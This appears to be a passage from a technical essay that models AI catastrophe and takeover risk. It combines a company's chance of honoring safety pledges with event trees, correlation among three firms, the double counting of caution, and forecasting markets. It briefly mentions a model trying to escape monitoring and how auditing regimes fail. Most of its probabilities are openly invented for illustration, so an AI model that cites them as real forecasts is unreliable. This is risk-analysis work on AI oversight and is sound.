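The two-outcome formula now has all three of its inputs. Take P_race as 0.75 and P_kept as 0.40, the AI Futures Project's figures for a full-speed takeoff and for one under a safety-case regime. Take q as 0.31, the product of the four invented chances in the event tree. Then

P = 0.31 × 0.40 + 0.69 × 0.75 = 0.64

The risk removed, D, is 0.35, so each change of ten percentage points in q changes the estimate by 3.5 points. In the milder case, where the two risks are 0.25 and 0.10, the same q gives an estimate of about 20 percent, and a ten-point change in q changes it by 1.5 points. These results are illustrations, because the chances behind q are invented and the AI Futures Project offered its risks only as an example.

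### A separate risk for each failure

The formula treats every failure as equally bad. The remedy is to give each branch of the event tree its own risk, multiply that risk by the branch's probability, and add up the results.

If some safeguards survive an open revision and the risk in that branch is 65 percent, an invented figure, the estimate falls from 64 to about 61 percent. If partial and abandoned responses each achieve half of the full cut in cumulative hazard, their hazard is 0.95, halfway between 1.386 (no cut) and 0.511 (full cut), and the risk in those branches is 61 percent.

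| Outcome | Chance (invented) | Catastrophe risk | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honored | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.124 |
| Openly revised | 0.30 | 0.65 (invented) | 0.195 |
| Trigger not declared | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.105 |
| Response made only in part | 0.17 | 0.61 (half effect, invented) | 0.104 |
| Response abandoned early | 0.08 | 0.61 (half effect, invented) | 0.049 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.58 |

The estimate has dropped six points without any change in q. The risk in a branch can also be higher than P_race. If people relied on a promise that the company was quietly ignoring, the risk in the undeclared branch might be 0.80 instead of 0.75, which would add 0.7 points to the total.

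### Three firms instead of one

The calculation so far includes only one company, which either keeps or breaks the promise. But Lifland and colleagues assumed three frontier companies when they converted their 40 percent into a limit of roughly 1 percent a month for each. Three companies at 1 percent a month for 18 months give a cumulative hazard of 0.54, or a 42 percent probability. The 40 percent therefore applies when all three comply.

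Suppose the response works only if all three companies honor their commitments, and the risk otherwise stays at 0.75. If each company has a 0.31 chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance that all three do is 0.31 cubed, or about 0.03. The estimate is then 74 percent, so the commitments reduce the risk by about one point. If the companies' choices are fully linked, so that all honor their commitments or none do, the chance is again 0.31. The estimate then returns to 64 percent, and the commitments reduce the risk by 11 points.

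Each company is equally reliable whether the companies' choices are independent or linked. Starting from independence, raising every company's q by ten points lowers the estimate by only 1.4 points, while linking their choices lowers it by ten points. Getting the same reduction without linkage would require raising each company's q from 0.31 to 0.68. Linkage can therefore matter more than q, and a careful estimate of q for one company can be nearly useless if the modeler then assumes independence without considering whether it holds.

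Real companies fall somewhere in between. Touzet and colleagues describe two tools for this. One, a Bayesian network, represents dependence as conditional probabilities along a chain of causes. Suppose one company decides first, and each of the others honors its promise 80 percent of the time if the first company did and 9 percent of the time if it didn't. Each company still has a 31 percent overall chance of honoring its promise. All three do so in 0.31 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 20 percent, of cases, and the estimate is 68 percent.

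A copula represents dependence without a causal story. In a common version, the modeler draws a hidden "willingness" score for each company from a normal distribution, makes the scores correlate, and counts a promise as honored if the score is above a cutoff. The cutoff keeps each company's own chance at 0.31. With a correlation of 0.5 between the scores, all three honor about 11 percent of the time, and the estimate is 71 percent. (The 80 percent, the 9 percent and the correlation are all invented.)

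Linkage doesn't always lower the risk. Its effect depends on how the companies' responses combine.

| How the three responses combine (q = 0.31, invented) | Independent choices | Fully linked choices |
|---|---|---|
| Works only if all three honor | 74% | 64% |
| Each company removes a third of the hazard cut | 66% | 64% |
| One company is enough | 51% | 64% |

The top row fits a pause best, because the frontier still advances if even one company continues. The middle row is a closer fit for safeguards that each company applies to its own models. The bottom row might apply to a promise to publish safety research that every developer can use, where three independent chances are better than one shared chance.

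Lifland and colleagues give a reason to expect companies that pace themselves voluntarily to tend to succeed or fail together. They think companies could slow down in small reciprocal steps if all of them trusted the same risk assessments, but one company's defection could send everyone back to racing. A model of such an arrangement should therefore include the chance that it collapses partway through.

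Uncertainty about q also links the three companies' behavior somewhat, because they share the same q. Under the Beta(2, 3) distribution from the three coded cases, all three companies honor their commitments 11 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent if q is known to be exactly 0.40.

### When q and D move together

The same outside conditions can affect both the chance that a company keeps its promise and the value of keeping it. In any one possible world, the estimate is P_race − q × D. Averaging over worlds gives E[P_race] − E[qD], where E means the average. The covariance of q and D is defined as E[qD] − E[q]E[D], so

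P = E[P_race] − E[q]E[D] − Cov(q, D)

Multiplying an average q by an average D leaves out the last term. An example with two equally likely worlds and invented figures shows how much this matters.

| | Close race | Wide lead | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.315 |
| P_race | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| P_kept | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Catastrophe risk | 77.5% | 46% | 62% |

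Using only the average values of q, P_race and P_kept gives an estimate of 64 percent. The true average is 62 percent because a wide lead makes a pause both easier to keep and more useful, since no rival is close enough to take the paused developer's place.

The covariance has the opposite sign if companies keep mainly the promises that matter least. They might honor an easy commitment to filter dangerous requests and drop a difficult commitment to pause, even though the pause would remove more risk. Fear could have a similar effect. Suppose leaders honor a promise only 20 percent of the time if the trigger comes at the start of the takeoff period, but 60 percent of the time in month 15, when the models have become frightening. (Both percentages are invented.) In Gan's model, a 12-month pause removes 35 points of risk at the start and only 8 points in month 15. If the two dates are equally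 likely, the catastrophe estimate is 69 percent, whereas multiplying the average chance of honoring the promise by the average risk reduction would give 66 percent.

This error is limited because the covariance of q and D can't exceed the product of their standard deviations. In the table, these are 0.215 for q and 0.10 for D, so the error is at most about two percentage points. A modeler who is fairly sure of either q or D can usually ignore the covariance, but should check the product of the standard deviations first.

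The state of the race also makes the companies' decisions correlated, because it affects every company's q. If all three companies in the table must honor their commitments and they decide independently within each world, all three do so 0.1 percent of the time in the close race and 15 percent of the time in the wide lead. The average is 7.5 percent, more than double the 3 percent from cubing the average q, and the catastrophe risk is 72 percent. A simulation should therefore draw the state of the race first, then the risks and each company's q given that state, and then the companies' decisions.

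### Caution that is already inside P_race

Many published forecasts are unsuitable as P_race because they are overall estimates that already allow for some caution by companies and governments. Using one as P_race counts that caution twice.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) on the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 10 percent if AI progress is rapid up to 2030, and at 2 percent if it is slow. Some forecasters expected warning events to bring protective rules before such a disaster could happen. Their numbers already include a response, so multiplying them by q would count that response twice. The panel was also forecasting mass deaths, while the AI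 Futures Project's 75 percent is for AI takeover, so P_race from one source shouldn't be combined with P_kept from the other.

A modeler can undo the double counting if they know what the forecaster assumed. Suppose a forecaster gives 25 percent and already expects a 0.31 chance of a response that removes 63 percent of the cumulative hazard, as in Gan's model. Then P_race is about 31 percent and P_kept is about 13 percent, and their weighted average is the forecaster's 25 percent. That 25 percent is already the final estimate. Treating it as P_race and applying q again gives 20 percent, which subtracts five points for caution that the forecaster had already counted.

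A reviewer should ask whoever supplied P_race what they assumed would happen when a model reached the trigger. If nobody knows, the modeler should run the estimate both ways and publish both results, here 20 and 25 percent.

Gan's 75 percent passes this test because full speed in the model means a lab's usual use of compute with no regulation. But it may leave out too much. In the LEAP survey, the median expert and the median superforecaster (a person with a strong forecasting record) both gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count as restricting an initial release because Anthropic had already released them.

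Governments might therefore reduce the risk even if every company broke its promise. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a government restriction lowers the risk after a broken promise from 0.75 to 0.60, another invented figure. The average risk after a broken promise is then 0.675, and the overall estimate falls from 64 percent to 59 percent. A ban on public release alone would lower the estimate by less.

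### Promises inside a developer's own risk estimate

A company's risk report can contain the reverse error. If its authors argue that risk is low because staff would shut down a model that tried to escape monitoring, the conclusion depends on the staff actually doing so. An estimate that takes this for granted is P_kept, even if the authors present it as the overall risk. It is too low by

(1 − q) × D

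which comes to 0.69 × 0.35, or 24 points, in the main example. Reviewers should look for statements about what the company *would* do, assign each a chance, and recalculate.

Lifland and colleagues raise a version of this problem for outside assessors. They expect companies to need contingency plans for surprises, such as a training run that produces a more capable model than planned. An assessor would also need evidence that internal controls are strong enough to ensure the company follows those plans. Without such evidence, a plan is another promise with its own q. Existing assessments are often not specific enough for this correction. Lifland and colleagues point out that the METR risk report they cite gives no quantitative estimates, so a reviewer has no number to adjust for the promises in it.

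Academic models can make the same assumption openly. Gan, for example, assumes that the lab follows whatever rule the regulator sets. That is the right assumption for calculating P_kept, and the results are misleading only if someone quotes them as forecasts.

### What the result rests on

Once the estimate passes these checks, a reviewer can vary one input at a time and see how much the result changes. The main example starts at 64 percent.

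| Input changed | Range tried | Catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|
| q | 0.10 to 0.75, the 90 percent interval from the three coded cases | 72% to 49% |
| Productivity of safety research | Half to double Gan's value (P_kept of 0.57 to 0.17) | 69% to 57% |
| Linkage, if all three firms must honor | Independent to fully linked | 74% to 64% |
| Overall danger | P_race of 0.10 and P_kept of 0.04, instead of 0.75 and 0.40 | 8% |

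The overall level of danger matters far more than anything about the commitment, so a review of whether AI development is acceptably safe should focus mostly on P_race. Someone deciding whether to strengthen a commitment should look instead at q × D, the risk the promise removes. In Gan's comparisons, which cover four danger levels from a P_race of 75 percent down to 5 percent, a q of 0.31 cuts the risk by 14 to 19 percent of its starting value. People with very different estimates of the danger can therefore roughly agree on the share of it that the promise removes.

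Linkage is the input most likely to change that second answer, because it moves the promise's value from 11 points to one.

D also has a weakness that the range in the table doesn't fully cover. P_kept came from a safety-case regime, and the AI Futures Project's own blog has since published a skeptical assessment of it. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody currently knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgments under heavy pressure to let development continue, so dangerous models would probably be approved. Westover adds that even accurate auditors might stop a company too late, and that a rule about deploying models does nothing to prevent the theft of research ideas.

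If Westover is right, a company could comply fully and still leave most of the danger in place. If P_kept were 0.60, an invented figure, D would fall to 0.15 and the estimate would rise to 70 percent. Even certain compliance would then lower the risk only from 75 to 60 percent, which favors redesigning the response over arguing about q.

Changing inputs one at a time misses their interactions. If the three firms decide independently, for instance, the range for q moves the estimate only between 75 and 60 percent. A Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation thousands of times with inputs drawn from their distributions, captures these interactions. But Touzet and colleagues caution that its output is only as reliable as the input distributions, and those for q come mostly from judgment.

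### Asking forecasters for q

A question about q needs to specify the company, the trigger, the full response, the exit condition and a deadline. It also needs to be conditional on a model reaching the trigger, because q is the chance of a response in that case. The question should state who decides whether a model has reached the trigger, since otherwise a company that never declares it would not be counted.

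Forecasters can answer the event tree's four questions separately and also estimate q directly. The two results often won't match. For example, answering 0.8 at each of the four steps implies a q of 0.41, which may be lower than the forecaster expected. The facilitator can then ask which answer the forecaster wants to change.

Touzet and colleagues recommend structured methods such as Delphi, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's reasoning between rounds. Anonymity matters because some of the best-informed people work for the companies or hope to. Recent events can also distort the answers, since people tend to judge vivid events as more likely. A panel that met just after OpenAI's August pause would probably have given a higher q than one that met just after Anthropic withdrew its promise.

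Modelers could estimate q by adapting a cybersecurity study that Touzet and colleagues describe. Its experts saw increasingly difficult tasks that an AI model could solve, and at each level estimated the chance that attackers with that model would succeed at a given step. For q, experts could instead see increasingly burdensome responses, such as a two-week hold on release, a one-month pause in training and a six-month pause, and estimate q for each. Their estimates would show how quickly q falls as the company gives up more, and a modeler could compare them with the competition rule.

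Panels can also mix kinds of expertise. In 2023, the forecasting site Metaculus brought its professional forecasters together with subject-matter experts for two days to evaluate policies for reducing AI risk. A panel estimating q could include both forecasters, who know more about how often organizations abandon plans, and insiders, who know more about whether a given safeguard is feasible.

Forecasts need to be reported as carefully as the questions are worded. LEAP once asked experts what share of the panel would later say that the state of AI most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23 percent, which the original report presented as a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording after critics objected in the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*.

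The same slip would be easy to make with q, since someone has to judge whether a disputed case like Astra counts as honored. Suppose every panelist is certain that a company will deliver half of its promised response, and expects 40 percent of judges to call that "honored". Their average answer would be 40 percent, although they all believe the chance of a full response is zero. (These figures are invented.)

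### Published forecasts of a pause

Several forecasting questions come close to q, but none asks whether a company will keep a named promise once its trigger is met.

The best-known prediction market on an AI safety pause is probably a contract on Kalshi. Under its terms, *AIPAUSE*, the contract pays out if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind pauses training or development of any model, or any other AI research, for safety reasons. The terms don't specify what must trigger the pause or how long it must last. In June 2026, the contract for a pause before 2027 stood at 13 percent, according to *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*, a page from Solflare, a crypto wallet company that lists the market.

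Turning that price into q requires two more numbers. Let t be the chance that a model reaches a trigger before the deadline, and s the chance that a company pauses without one. For a single company, ignoring trading frictions,

price = t × q + (1 − t) × s

With an invented s of 0.05, a market price of 13 percent implies a q of 0.45 if t is 0.2, but only 0.18 if t is 0.6, so we can't determine q from the price alone. The company's own staff might know better, but they may not trade on the contract.

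OpenAI's two-week halt in reinforcement learning that August seems to meet the contract's terms, although no capability trigger caused it. A payout on that basis would be evidence that companies sometimes pause, which helps in estimating s but not much in estimating q.

Older questions had narrower terms and lower forecasts. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024) asked about a pause in all training runs above a certain size before 2026. The forecast fell from 2.5 percent in June 2025 to 0.1 percent by November. Much of that fall would have happened regardless of what forecasters believed about companies' honesty, because less time remained before the deadline. A Manifold market listed beside Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* gave OpenAI a 16 percent chance of voluntarily pausing capabilities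 research before 2027.

Whether Anthropic's delay in November 2026 counts as a pause depends on the question's wording. Postponing a single pretraining run might count as pausing "development" under Kalshi's terms, but probably not as pausing all large runs under Metaculus's. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that Anthropic had also moved a significant number of researchers to alignment and safety work, which might reduce risk more than the delay but wouldn't count toward either question.

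Other forecasting questions are about whether companies will make new promises. In November 2025, Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023) gave a 0.5 percent chance that three labs would jointly commit to limiting their models' capabilities before 2026. In July 2026, the forecast in Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Meta, or Alphabet CEO pledge AI autonomy limits before 2027?* was 10 percent. The joint-statement question is the closest thing to a published forecast about linkage. Its low figure is a mild reason to put some weight on the independent case, although companies can also follow one another without signing anything.

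### Reporting a range

When forecasts are this indirect, a single value of q leaves out most of what the forecasters think. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. A report on q should show both sources of variation.

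Forecasters' own uncertainty and the disagreement between them add up as variances. Suppose one forecaster's average q is 0.25 and another's is 0.55, each with a standard deviation of 0.15. These figures are invented so that the two sources contribute equally. The combined variance is 0.15² for the forecasters' own uncertainty plus 0.15² for their disagreement, since each average is 0.15 from the midpoint. The combined standard deviation is about 0.21. Reporting the midpoint of 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.15 would understate the panel's uncertainty.

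In the main example, the first forecaster's one-standard-deviation range for catastrophe risk is about 61 to 72 percent, and the second's is about 51 to 61 percent. The pooled estimate is 61 percent, at the edge of both ranges. Publishing the two ranges side by side shows that the forecasters disagree about companies, even though they used the same figures for the danger.

Touzet and colleagues describe a scale, developed by the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, that ranks ways of presenting uncertainty by how informative they are. A single best estimate is in the middle, a probability curve is above it, and a family of curves showing how far the experts' judgments diverge is at the top. Touzet and colleagues also warn that people give too much weight to precise-looking numbers. Because this model has so many invented inputs, it is better to report its result as "roughly 50 to 75 percent,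 depending mainly on whether companies act together" than as 64 percent.
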